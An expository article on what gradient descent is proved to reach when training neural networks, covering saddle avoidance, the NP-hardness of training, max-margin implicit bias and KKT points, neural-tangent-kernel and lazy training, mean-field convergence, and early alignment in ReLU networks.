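# Global minima, KKT points and implicit bias: what gradient descent is proved to reach in neural network training

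## The training loss, the margin problem and KKT points

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets using examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a picture, with a label. A loss function assigns a penalty to the mismatch between the network's output and the label, and the training loss is the sum of these penalties over all the examples.

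Nearly everyone trains neural networks with gradient descent or a method derived from it. Gradient descent usually starts from random weights, computes the direction in which a small change would lower the loss fastest, takes a short step that way, and repeats. Each step uses only the slope at the current weights and no information about the lowest attainable loss, yet on large networks the procedure often drives the training loss almost to zero. A large network can fit the same examples with very many different weight settings. Most of these would do badly on new inputs, but gradient descent tends to find one that does well. Theorists call this preference among equally good fits the algorithm's implicit bias.

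There are theorems about both puzzles, but they prove much less than "gradient descent finds the best network". Explaining how much less requires some definitions.

### Where gradient descent can stop

Write θ for the list of all parameters, Φ(θ; x) for the network's output on an input x, and x_1, …, x_n for the training inputs, with labels y_1, …, y_n. Much of the theory concerns classification into two classes, where every label is +1 or −1 and the sign of the output is the network's answer. The product y_i Φ(θ; x_i) is then positive exactly when the network gets example i right, and the training loss is

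ℒ(θ) = ℓ(y_1 Φ(θ; x_1)) + … + ℓ(y_n Φ(θ; x_n)),

with ℓ(q) = ln(1 + e^(−q)) for the logistic loss and ℓ(q) = e^(−q) for the exponential loss. In regression, where labels can be any numbers, the usual penalty is the squared difference between output and label. Gradient descent with step size η makes the update

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇ℒ(θ(t)),

where ∇ℒ, the gradient, is the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps: θ moves continuously with velocity −∇ℒ(θ). Most of the theorems are about gradient flow, which is easier to analyse.

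A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. If the slope of a convex function is zero at a point, that point is a global minimum, meaning the function has no lower value anywhere. There may be more than one such point. Losses of neural networks are generally not convex. For example, the smallest two-layer network has one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second, with no nonlinearity. On a single training example with input 1 and label 1, its squared loss is (ab − 1)². This loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), so it is not convex.

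Both slopes are also zero at (0, 0), so it is a stationary point. It is a saddle rather than a minimum, because the loss falls away from it along the line a = b and rises along a = −b. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any point in its immediate neighbourhood, and it is spurious if its loss is higher than the global minimum. The toy loss has no spurious local minimum, because its only stationary points are the saddle and the points with ab = 1, where the loss is zero.

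In general, gradient descent has guarantees only about stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Suppose that the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved. Then a step of size η < 2/β lowers the loss by at least η(1 − βη/2) times the squared length of the gradient. Because the loss cannot go below zero, these reductions have a finite total, so the gradient must shrink to zero. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) summarizes what is known for general non-convex problems in the same way: gradient descent finds a stationary point in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Even this guarantee depends on the bound β, which many networks violate. For example, the loss of a network of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for a weighted input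 z, has kinks where the gradient jumps.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent with a fixed step below 1/β and a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle, a stationary point where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. For a quadratic loss with a saddle at the origin and curvature h_j along coordinate j, each step multiplies that coordinate by 1 − ηh_j. The coordinate shrinks towards the saddle if the curvature is positive and grows if it is negative. The iterates therefore converge to the saddle only if they start at exactly zero in every direction of negative curvature, which has probability zero for a random start. In the toy network, the starting points near the saddle that converge to it lie on the line a = −b, which has no area. For general losses, Lee and colleagues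 use a theorem from dynamical systems to show that such points near a strict saddle lie on a surface of zero volume. They then extend the result to starting points farther away by showing that sets of zero volume still have zero volume when gradient descent is run backwards.

Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, removed the need for the bound β, but their guarantee holds for almost every step size instead of every small one. The toy loss needs this version because its slopes change ever faster as a and b grow. They also covered a method that chooses its step size as it runs. The guarantee still applies only to strict saddles. On the function x³, for example, gradient descent started slightly above zero converges to the stationary point at zero, although the function keeps decreasing below zero.

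These guarantees don't bound how long gradient descent takes, and Du and colleagues showed that it can take exponentially long. They built a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d saddles in turn before it reaches a local minimum. While the iterates are near one saddle, they drift closer to the next, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor and the total time grows exponentially in d. This happens even with ordinary random initialization, either uniform on a cube or Gaussian. Adding a little random noise whenever the gradient gets small reduces the time to polynomial in d. Because the function was constructed to make gradient descent slow, the result limits what anyone can prove in general but does not imply that real training runs stall.

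Spurious local minima are a harder obstacle than saddles, because a method that avoids saddles can still converge to a spurious local minimum. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives a computer-assisted proof that such minima exist for two-layer ReLU networks.

### Why nobody can promise the global minimum

Complexity theory all but rules out a fast training algorithm, whether gradient descent or another, that always reaches a global minimum. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* considers a network of two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which fires or not according to whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. It proves that deciding whether some setting of the weights classifies a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete. A fast algorithm that always answered this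 question would also solve the travelling salesman problem and thousands of others for which nobody has found a fast algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Their proof translates set splitting, a known hard problem, into training data. In set splitting, one must divide objects into two teams so that no group on a given list ends up entirely on one team. Blum and Rivest give each object its own input coordinate. The origin is a positive example. Each object becomes a negative example with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and each listed group becomes a positive example with a 1 for every member and 0 elsewhere. Each hidden neuron defines a plane through the input space. The first team consists of the objects that the first plane cuts off from the origin, and the second team consists of those that only the second plane cuts off. If a whole group were on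 the first team, the first plane would cut off each member and therefore their sum, but that sum is a positive example and must stay on the origin's side. The same argument applies to the second team. So a network that fits the data in this way yields a valid split, and a valid split yields such a network. Six additional examples exclude the other ways in which the output neuron could combine the two planes.

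Threshold neurons have zero slope wherever the slope is defined, so gradient descent could not train this network, but later results cover ReLU neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the lowest loss is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks, deciding whether a perfect fit exists is NP-hard even when inputs have only two coordinates. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the lowest loss would have to reach zero loss whenever a perfect fit exists, so no polynomial-time algorithm can give that guarantee unless P = NP.

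These results concern the worst case. Unless P = NP, every fast training algorithm, including gradient descent, fails on some datasets, but the theorems don't establish whether such datasets arise in practice. They also depend on the network being small relative to the data. Froese and Hertrich exclude the case of at least as many hidden neurons as examples, since a two-layer ReLU network of that size can fit any labels exactly, provided that no input appears twice with different labels. Blum and Rivest had already shown that a bigger model can make the same data easy to fit. For a variant of their network that is also hard to train, a single threshold neuron fits the same examples once it receives the products of pairs of inputs as extra inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. Positive results on the training loss therefore need further assumptions about the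 width of the network or the data.

### A loss with no minimum

The logistic and exponential losses are positive for every finite q and fall towards zero as q grows. The logistic loss, for example, is about 0.31 at q = 1, 0.0067 at q = 5 and 0.000045 at q = 10. The training loss is therefore never exactly zero. But if some weights classify every example correctly, and scaling up the weights scales up the outputs, then repeatedly doubling those weights brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. In that case the infimum of the loss is zero and no finite weights reach it, so the loss has no global minimum.

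*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that the training loss of a linear classifier, whose output is w·x for a weight vector w, has no finite stationary point if some vector w* classifies every example correctly. At any w, each example contributes a negative amount to the slope of the loss in the direction w*, so the total slope in that direction is never zero. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient to zero, so the weights must grow to infinity. Every example ends up on the correct side, and the loss tends to its infimum.

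A similar computation works for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants that neurons may add to their weighted inputs) are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. If such a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights θ always lowers the loss, so θ cannot be a stationary point.

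A loss that approaches zero therefore does little to identify which classifier training has produced, because the loss goes to zero along every direction of the weights that classifies the examples correctly. Scaling θ by a positive factor leaves the sign of every output unchanged, so the classifier depends only on the direction θ/‖θ‖. The question is then which direction the weights approach as their length grows without limit.

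### The max-margin problem and its KKT conditions

The natural candidate is the direction with the largest margin. The margin of a network on the training set is the smallest of the numbers y_i Φ(θ; x_i), that is, its value on the example that the network gets right most narrowly. Scaling up θ inflates the margin for free, so the fair comparison is the normalized margin, the margin divided by ‖θ‖^L. The max-margin problem turns the comparison around. It fixes the margin and looks for the shortest weights that achieve it:

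minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

Lyu and Li (2019) explain in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* why maximizing the normalized margin is equivalent to minimizing half the squared norm of the weights, subject to every training example having margin at least 1. If the network is homogeneous of order L and the smallest margin q is positive, multiplying the weights by q^(−1/L) makes them satisfy the constraints. The rescaled weights have half squared norm ½γ^(−2/L), where γ is the normalized margin, and this is smallest where γ is largest.

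The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, are the standard first-order test for such constrained problems. They extend the rule that the gradient vanishes at a minimum. Weights θ pass the test, and are then a KKT point, if there are numbers λ_1, …, λ_n, the multipliers, such that

- y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i (feasibility);
- λ_i ≥ 0 for every i;
- θ = λ_1 y_1 ∇Φ(θ; x_1) + … + λ_n y_n ∇Φ(θ; x_n), where ∇ takes slopes in the weights;
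- λ_i = 0 for every example with y_i Φ(θ; x_i) > 1.

Under the third condition, the weights are a sum of the individual examples' gradients with coefficients λ_i, and under the fourth, only examples exactly on the margin contribute to it. One can picture each of these examples pushing the weights outward with force λ_i while the norm pulls them towards zero, with the forces balancing at a KKT point.

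A ReLU network's output has no single gradient at a kink, so the conditions use the Clarke subdifferential there. This is the set of all limits of gradients at kink-free points approaching the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For one ReLU at zero, it contains every slope from 0 to 1. The third condition then requires only that some choice of elements from these sets satisfies the equation.

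Lyu and Li showed that for homogeneous networks every global optimum of the max-margin problem is a KKT point. The converse holds when the problem is convex but can fail otherwise. The constraints are not convex for a neural network with more than one layer. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), Vardi, Shamir and Srebro compare a KKT point of such a problem to a point with zero gradient in unconstrained minimization, since either could be a global optimum, a local optimum, or neither.

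### The linear case, worked through

For a linear classifier the test is conclusive, and a problem with two examples illustrates each part of it. The inputs are (3, 0) and (1, 1), both with label +1, and the output is w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2. The constraints are then 3w_1 ≥ 1 and w_1 + w_2 ≥ 1.

The solution is w = (1/2, 1/2). Its output is 3/2 on the first example and exactly 1 on the second. Since 3/2 is above 1, the first multiplier must be 0. The gradient of a linear output in the weights is the input itself, so the third condition is (1/2, 1/2) = 0·(3, 0) + λ_2·(1, 1), and λ_2 = 1/2 solves it.

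Both constraints hold with equality at the corner w = (1/3, 2/3), but it is not a KKT point. Writing w as a combination of the two inputs requires the multipliers −1/9 and 2/3, and KKT multipliers cannot be negative. The corner has squared norm 5/9 and normalized margin about 1.34, compared with 1/2 and √2 (about 1.41) at the solution.

Passing the test proves optimality here because any other weights v that meet the constraints must be at least as long as w. Since w = λ_1 y_1 x_1 + … + λ_n y_n x_n, the product w·v is the sum of the terms λ_i y_i (x_i·v). Each term is at least λ_i, because v meets its constraints and λ_i is not negative. The λ_i add up to ‖w‖², because λ_i is positive only where y_i (x_i·w) = 1. So w·v ≥ ‖w‖², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ‖v‖ ≥ ‖w‖. This argument uses the same vectors x_i for w and v. In a network with several layers, the gradient ∇Φ(θ; x_i) takes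 the place of x_i and changes with θ. The proof then fails, because a weighted sum of gradients that meets the condition at one θ gives no bound on weights far away.

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this optimum on its own. For any linearly separable dataset (some w gets every example right) and a loss with an exponential tail such as the logistic, from any starting point and with a small enough fixed step, the weights after t steps are

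w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the max-margin problem and the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like ln ln t. So w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. In the example, any fixed step below about 0.79 is small enough for the logistic loss, and the weights turn towards the diagonal (1/2, 1/2).

For large outputs, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to e^(−q), where q is its current output times its label. Along ŵ ln t, the second example has output ln t and its contribution shrinks like 1/t, while the first has output 1.5 ln t and its contribution shrinks like 1/t^1.5. The ratio of the first contribution to the second therefore goes to zero. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margin move the weights, each with a non-negative coefficient, as the KKT conditions of the max-margin problem require. The norm and the margin enter through the exponential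 tail of the loss and the geometry of gradient steps, although neither appears explicitly in the objective. Soudry and colleagues note that other optimizers, such as Adam, have a different bias.

The direction converges much more slowly than the loss. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction falls only like 1/ln t, or slightly slower on exceptional datasets. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the loss is about one in a million, while the distance is still about 0.07. Soudry and colleagues give this as one reason why training can keep improving a classifier long after it classifies every training example correctly. The slow convergence also means that a theorem about the limit may describe a classifier that no actual training run gets close to.

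For separable data and a linear classifier, gradient descent drives the loss to its infimum and selects the classifier with the largest margin. For neural networks, proving the first result does not establish the second. Lyu and Li's theorem for homogeneous networks, for instance, assumes that training has already classified every example correctly, and it guarantees only a KKT point of the margin problem, whereas the linear theorem guarantees an optimum. In each of the following cases, whether the training loss reaches its infimum is therefore a separate question from whether the solution that training selects is optimal for the margin or norm problem.

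## Wide networks that provably reach zero training loss

The square loss is zero when the network fits every training example, so a network large enough to fit the data has a global minimum with zero loss. Gradient flow has been proved to reach such a minimum under several different sets of assumptions about the width, the initialization and the data, and most of the proofs use the same inequality.

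### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Write r_i = Φ(θ; x_i) − y_i for the error on example i, so that ℒ(θ) = r_1² + … + r_n². The loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality at θ, with constant μ > 0, if

‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≥ μ ℒ(θ).

The slope can then be small only where the loss is small. In particular, any stationary point where the inequality holds has zero loss, which excludes both saddles and spurious local minima. Exponential decay under gradient flow follows in three lines:

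dℒ/dt = −‖∇ℒ(θ)‖², because θ moves with velocity −∇ℒ(θ);

dℒ/dt ≤ −μ ℒ, by the inequality;

ℒ(θ(t)) ≤ e^(−μt) ℒ(θ(0)), because the second line makes e^(μt) ℒ non-increasing.

The inequality has to hold only where training goes. The square root of the loss falls at least ½√μ times as fast as the weights move, so the training path has length at most 2√(ℒ(θ(0))/μ). If the inequality holds throughout a ball of that radius around θ(0), gradient flow cannot leave the ball and converges to a global minimum inside it.

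Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) give a similar result for gradient descent with finite steps in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. They argue that this inequality, not convexity, is the right tool for models with more parameters than examples, because the zero-loss points of such a model usually form a curved surface, like the hyperbola ab = 1 in the toy network with loss (ab − 1)². The minima of a convex function cannot form such a surface.

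The toy network also illustrates the inequality. Its loss (ab − 1)² has squared gradient norm 4(a² + b²)(ab − 1)², so the PL constant at (a, b) is 4(a² + b²), which is zero only at the saddle (0, 0). Gradient flow changes a at rate −2(ab − 1)b and b at rate −2(ab − 1)a, which keeps a² − b² constant. Therefore a² + b² never drops below the initial value of |a² − b²|, and the loss goes to zero exponentially fast from any start with |a| ≠ |b|.

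For a general network, the squared gradient is 4 times the sum over all pairs i, j of r_i r_j K_ij(θ), where

K_ij(θ) = ∇Φ(θ; x_i) · ∇Φ(θ; x_j).

The n × n matrix K is the tangent kernel, whose entry K_ij measures how much a gradient step on example j also changes the output on example i. The sum is at least λ_min(K) Σ r_i², where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K, so the PL inequality holds with μ = 4λ_min(K). With fewer parameters than examples, this eigenvalue is always zero because the n gradient vectors are linearly dependent. With more parameters, it is typically zero only on a small exceptional set, such as the single point (0, 0) in the toy network. Convergence therefore follows if training stays away from that set.

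### Networks so wide that the kernel barely changes

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and studied it in networks with smooth nonlinearities, whose layers are scaled by one over the square root of the width. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel at a random initialization converges to a fixed matrix K that depends on the inputs, the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. The kernel then stays at K over any fixed training time. The errors r obey dr/dt = −2Kr, so the part of the error along each eigenvector of K decays exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues also proved that all the eigenvalues are positive when the inputs lie on a sphere and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

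Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so the next step was to find a finite width that suffices. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, did this for the two-layer ReLU network

Φ(θ; x) = (1/√m) (a_1 max(0, w_1·x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x)),

with Gaussian first-layer weights w_r and random signs a_r that stay fixed. For this network K_ij is x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. The kernel can therefore change only when neurons change their activation patterns, that is, when they switch on or off for some training input.

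The proof bounds how often that happens. Let μ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at infinite width, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. As long as the actual kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above μ₀/2, the loss decays exponentially and each neuron moves a total of at most about n/(√m μ₀). A neuron that moves by a distance R can switch on or off for an input of length 1 only if its weighted input started within R of zero, which has probability at most about R. Each of the kernel's n² entries therefore changes by at most about R, and the whole kernel by at most about n²R. This change must be smaller than a fixed fraction of μ₀ to keep the eigenvalue above μ₀/2. With R = n/(√m μ₀), the width m must then be at least of order n⁶/μ₀⁴. The theorem requires a width of order n⁶/(μ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of failure over the random start.

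The kernel barely changes if the weights barely move, the weights barely move if the loss falls fast, and the loss falls fast if the kernel barely changes. These conditions depend on one another, but the argument isn't circular, because all of them hold at the start and none can be the first to fail. Until one failed, the others would have held with room to spare, and they would have prevented the failure.

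For a thousand examples, the n⁶ factor alone gives a width of 10¹⁸ neurons. Du and colleagues used only simple probability estimates and expected sharper ones to lower the required width. In their experiments on a thousand random points with random labels, wider networks trained faster, changed fewer activation patterns, and their weights stayed closer to their initial values, as expected from the proof.

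A month later, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to ReLU networks of any depth. The width must exceed a polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and 1/δ, where δ is now the smallest distance between two inputs. They did not optimize the exponents and acknowledge that the polynomial is too large for practical use. Their proof again relies on a PL inequality, which says that near the random initialization, the squared gradient norm is at least a constant times mδ/n² times the loss. The theorem also covers gradient descent on random batches of examples, as well as convolutional and residual networks. For classification, it guarantees that the trained network classifies every training example correctly.

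Allen-Zhu and colleagues also plotted the loss around the training path of a standard image classifier. Real training moves the weights farther from their initial values than the theorem allows, but the gradient remained large along the path, and following it still lowered the loss. This suggests that something like the PL inequality holds well beyond the region where anyone has proved it.

### What lazy training selects and what it leaves out

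Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named this regime lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) and attributed it more to scale than to width. Training is lazy when the loss falls a long way before the gradients of the network's outputs change noticeably. They proved that any smooth model whose output starts at zero trains this way if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor s. In a network that is homogeneous of degree L, multiplying the initial weights by α has the same effect as taking s = α^L. Wide networks with the factor 1/√m are lazy for the same reason, because that factor is large compared with the 1/m of a plain average over neurons.

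The toy network initially outputs zero when started at (α, 0). From (10, 0), gradient flow ends at about (10.0005, 0.1), and the tangent kernel a² + b² rises only from 100 to 100.02. From (0.1, 0), it ends at about (1.0025, 0.9975), and the kernel grows from 0.01 to 2. Both endpoints have zero loss and compute the same function, but the first weight vector has length about 10 and the second about √2, which is almost exactly the shortest possible with zero loss.

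The same example hints at the implicit bias of lazy training. Replace the network by its linearization around the starting weights θ₀,

Φ(θ₀; x) + ∇Φ(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀).

Every gradient of the linearized model's loss is a combination of the n fixed vectors ∇Φ(θ₀; x_i), so θ − θ₀ is always such a combination too. Let θ* be the limit of training and θ′ any other weights with which the linearized model fits the data. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so θ′ − θ* is perpendicular to all n vectors and therefore to θ* − θ₀. By Pythagoras,

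‖θ′ − θ₀‖² = ‖θ* − θ₀‖² + ‖θ′ − θ*‖².

θ* is the interpolating solution closest to the initialization θ₀. It satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing ½‖θ − θ₀‖² subject to fitting the data exactly. Because the constraints are linear in θ, this problem is convex, so the KKT point is its global optimum.

The real network has approximately the same bias. Chizat and colleagues showed that if its output is zero and its kernel is positive definite at initialization, the weights move a distance of order 1/s, while the gap between the real and linearized paths is of order (ln s)/s². For large s, the gap is therefore negligible even compared with the movement.

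In the lazy regime, we therefore know which solution training selects as well as whether it fits the data. The selected solution is the one closest to the random initialization, which need not have a small norm or a large margin. The weights keep roughly the norm they began with, as in the run from (10, 0).

A lazy network also does not learn features, the quantities that hidden neurons compute from the input. Its neurons stay close to their random initial directions, and training only fits a linear model on top of what they already compute. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on data generated by a network of three neurons. With a small initialization, the neurons turned towards the directions of those three neurons, while with a large one they hardly moved, and the network fitted the training data but had higher error on new inputs. This error grew with the initialization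 scale until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model. The deep convolutional networks they tested on images also did worse as training became lazier, in some cases no better than classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

Lazy training also doesn't guarantee a global minimum when the network has too few parameters to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues proved that gradient flow then converges to a local minimum, which in general is not global because weights farther from their initial values may give a lower loss.

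### A network as a distribution over neurons

In Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, the neurons do move. The theorem concerns two-layer networks whose output is a plain average over neurons,

Φ(θ; x) = (1/m) (φ(u_1; x) + … + φ(u_m; x)),

where u_j = (a_j, w_j) holds the weights of neuron j and φ(u; x) = a σ(w·x) is its contribution, with σ the nonlinearity. The output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, only on how many there are with each setting of the weights. One can therefore describe the network by a distribution ν over possible neurons. As m goes to infinity, ν can be any distribution, such as a uniform one over a sphere.

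Mixing two populations of neurons half and half averages their outputs, so the network's output is linear in the neuron distribution ν and the square loss is convex in ν. However, gradient descent does not mix populations. It moves each neuron continuously and cannot delete a neuron in one place and create another elsewhere. Some distributions are therefore stationary under gradient flow without being global minima.

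Let G(u) be the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small amount of neurons with weights u. For the square loss,

G(u) = 2r_1 φ(u; x_1) + … + 2r_n φ(u; x_n).

A distribution is a global minimum if and only if G is zero at every neuron in the distribution and nonnegative everywhere else. Gradient flow moves each neuron u with velocity −∇G(u), so stationarity guarantees only that ∇G is zero at the neurons in the distribution.

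Suppose φ is homogeneous of order 2, meaning that doubling u multiplies the contribution by four. The slope of G along u is then 2G(u), so G is zero wherever its slope is zero. In a stationary distribution, the slope is zero at every neuron, so G is zero there too. If the distribution is not optimal, there must be some direction with G(u) < 0, where adding neurons would lower the loss, but no neurons point in that direction.

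A neuron that pointed that way would grow exponentially, because its squared length changes at rate −4G(u) and G(u) is proportional to the squared length. It would also turn towards directions where G is even lower.

Chizat and Bach turned this into a proof by contradiction. If the flow converged to a distribution that is not a global minimum, G would also converge, and its limit would be negative on some region of directions. The region's boundary can be chosen so that G slopes downwards into the region, which means neurons inside cannot leave. They would then grow without limit, contradicting convergence.

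The proof must still show that some neurons are in the region. Chizat and Bach assume that the initial neurons form a closed shell, such as a sphere with neurons in every direction, so that any path from near the origin to far away must cross it. Gradient flow moves the shell continuously and cannot open a gap in it in finite time, so every direction still contains neurons, including the better one.

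The theorem also requires the contribution φ to be differentiable, with a derivative that does not change too abruptly, and it needs a technical regularity condition to ensure that one can draw the boundary. Most importantly, it assumes that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach think it probably does but could not prove it. Under these conditions the limit is a global minimum, and the loss of finite networks approaches the loss at that minimum as the width and the training time both go to infinity.

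ReLU neurons violate the smoothness condition because of their kink. Chizat and Bach proved a version for ReLU networks with fixed output signs, replacing each weight θ_k with θ_k|θ_k| to make each neuron's contribution differentiable. With the usual parameterization, the conclusion can fail. A companion theorem covers sigmoid neurons, whose response rises smoothly from 0 to 1, if the output weights start at zero and the inner weights cover all possible values.

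The theorem gives no convergence rate and does not specify a sufficient width. In experiments on small problems, a modest width was enough. On data generated by four ReLU neurons with two weights each, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. In higher dimensions too, training needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest exact solution contains. Fixing the neurons on a grid and training only the output weights makes the problem convex, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

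Many distributions can have zero loss, and the theorem does not determine which one training finds, so it implies nothing about norm or margin. If the training objective includes a penalty on the weights, the theorem applies to the sum of loss and penalty, and the limit minimizes that sum. For the logistic loss without a penalty, a separate theorem by Chizat and Bach (2020) identifies the classifier that training finds.

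### Nearly orthogonal data and a width of log n

The lazy theorems require a width polynomial in n, and the theorem on distributions requires infinite width. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves a result that requires only about log n neurons and holds for any scale of initialization, but it assumes that the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. The result is for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, where the output is an average over neurons and the loss is an average over examples.

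Their first assumption is that every output weight starts at least as large in absolute value as the length of its neuron's input weight vector, |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖. Gradient flow keeps a_j² − ‖w_j‖² constant, as it keeps a² − b² constant in the toy network, so a_j can never change sign. Standard software does not initialize networks this way, and Dana and colleagues drew the output weights specially to satisfy the condition.

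The second assumption limits the interaction between examples. Take the matrix of all inner products x_i·x_j, set its diagonal to zero, and measure its norm, that is, the most by which it can stretch a vector. This norm must be smaller than

(1/√n) × (shortest input length)² × (smallest label size / largest label size).

For random inputs of length about 1, the norm is roughly √(n/d), so the assumption holds with high probability once the input dimension d is larger than a constant times n². The labels must also be bounded away from zero.

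If the network has at least 4 ln(n/ε) neurons, then with probability at least 1 − ε over the random initialization, the loss converges to zero exponentially, eventually at a rate of at least a constant times 1/n. For n = 1,000 training examples and ε = 0.05, 40 neurons are enough, but the input dimension has to be on the order of a million.

The proof tracks the PL constant at the current weights, which is the ratio of the squared gradient norm to the loss, throughout training. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this ratio is positive as long as every example has at least one active neuron. At initialization, a given neuron is active on example i and has an output weight of the same sign as y_i with probability 1/4. The probability that some example has no such neuron among the m neurons is therefore at most n(3/4)^m, so a width logarithmic in n is enough to make it small.

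It remains to show that no example later loses all such neurons. For an example with a positive label, the argument follows the neuron that responds to it most strongly among those with positive output weights. If the network's output on the example is zero or negative, the second assumption ensures that the example's own effect on this neuron outweighs the combined effect of all the other examples, so the response grows and the example keeps an active neuron. If the output is positive, some neuron with a positive output weight must already be active on the example.

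For exactly orthogonal inputs, Dana and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the eventual rate, which lies between order 1/n and order 1/√n, up to a factor that depends on the width. Every order in between is possible if the network starts with each neuron active on its own group of examples. They conjecture that an ordinary random start gives 1/√n. To test this, they trained 500 networks on between 1,000 and 2,000 orthogonal examples in 2,000 dimensions, and the measured rates scaled roughly as 1/√n.

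Training begins at the slower rate of order 1/n and speeds up as the neurons grow. In the grouped setup, with a fixed number of groups and very many examples, the loss falls in steps, one per group, starting with the groups that have larger labels.

Training can fail when the assumption about initialization does not hold. Dana and colleagues constructed a failure with two orthogonal inputs, two neurons and output weights close to zero. The labels have opposite signs, the positive one is larger in magnitude, and both neurons start out active on both inputs. Fitting the larger label makes both output weights positive. Gradient descent can then reduce the error on the negative example only by lowering the neurons' responses to that input, until both are zero. A ReLU neuron that is off for an input receives no gradient from it, so the negative example is never fitted, although two neurons could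 fit both examples.

The theorem guarantees that training reaches zero loss, but not that the solution has any particular norm or margin. It holds for any initialization scale, including large ones, from which the toy network ended with weights of far larger norm than necessary.

The requirement on the dimension, by contrast, seems much stricter than necessary. In 100 dimensions, the condition d > n² would allow about ten examples. Dana and colleagues trained networks of about 39 neurons on between 2,500 and 3,500 random examples in 100 dimensions. Almost all runs reached zero loss up to 2,900 examples, and almost none did beyond 3,100. When they varied the dimension, the threshold grew in proportion to d, so they think a theorem with d proportional to n is feasible. Above the threshold, there are still networks of the same size that fit the data perfectly, but gradient descent stops finding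 them.

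## ReLU networks that stop short of the global minimum

Gradient descent can fail to fit the training data perfectly no matter how wide the network is. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on three examples, provided that the initial weights are small. The failure originates early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero.

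### Early alignment

The networks have the output

Φ(θ; x) = a_1 max(0, w_1·x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x),

and gradient flow trains both layers. The initial weights are random and of size about α/√m, so α sets the scale of the whole network at every width. Each output weight starts at least as large as the length of its neuron's input weights, |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖. Dana and colleagues use the same condition, under which output weights never change sign.

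Boursier and Flammarion take half the average squared error as the loss. A neuron with weights (a, w) then moves according to

dw/dt = a D and da/dt = w·D,

where D is 1/n times the sum of (y_i − Φ(θ; x_i)) x_i over the inputs on which the neuron is active. While all weights are small, Φ is almost zero, and D depends only on the labels and the neuron's activation pattern. For a neuron with a > 0, the ratio u = w/a points in the direction of w and obeys

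du/dt = D − (u·D) u.

The scale α does not appear in this equation, so a neuron turns equally fast however small it is. But its size grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it takes time proportional to ln(1/α) to grow from α to 1. If α is small enough, the neurons finish turning long before they are large enough to affect the output.

Neurons with positive output weights turn so as to increase

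A(w) = (1/n) (y_1 max(0, w·x_1) + … + y_n max(0, w·x_n))

over vectors w of length 1. This function measures how strongly a neuron's response correlates with the labels. Neurons with negative output weights turn so as to decrease it. Up to a factor, A is the function G from Chizat and Bach's infinite-width theorem, evaluated at a network whose output is zero. Because A is linear within each group of directions that share an activation pattern, each pattern contributes at most one stationary direction, and many contribute none. Earlier papers that followed training from start to finish on particular datasets mostly found one or two such directions.

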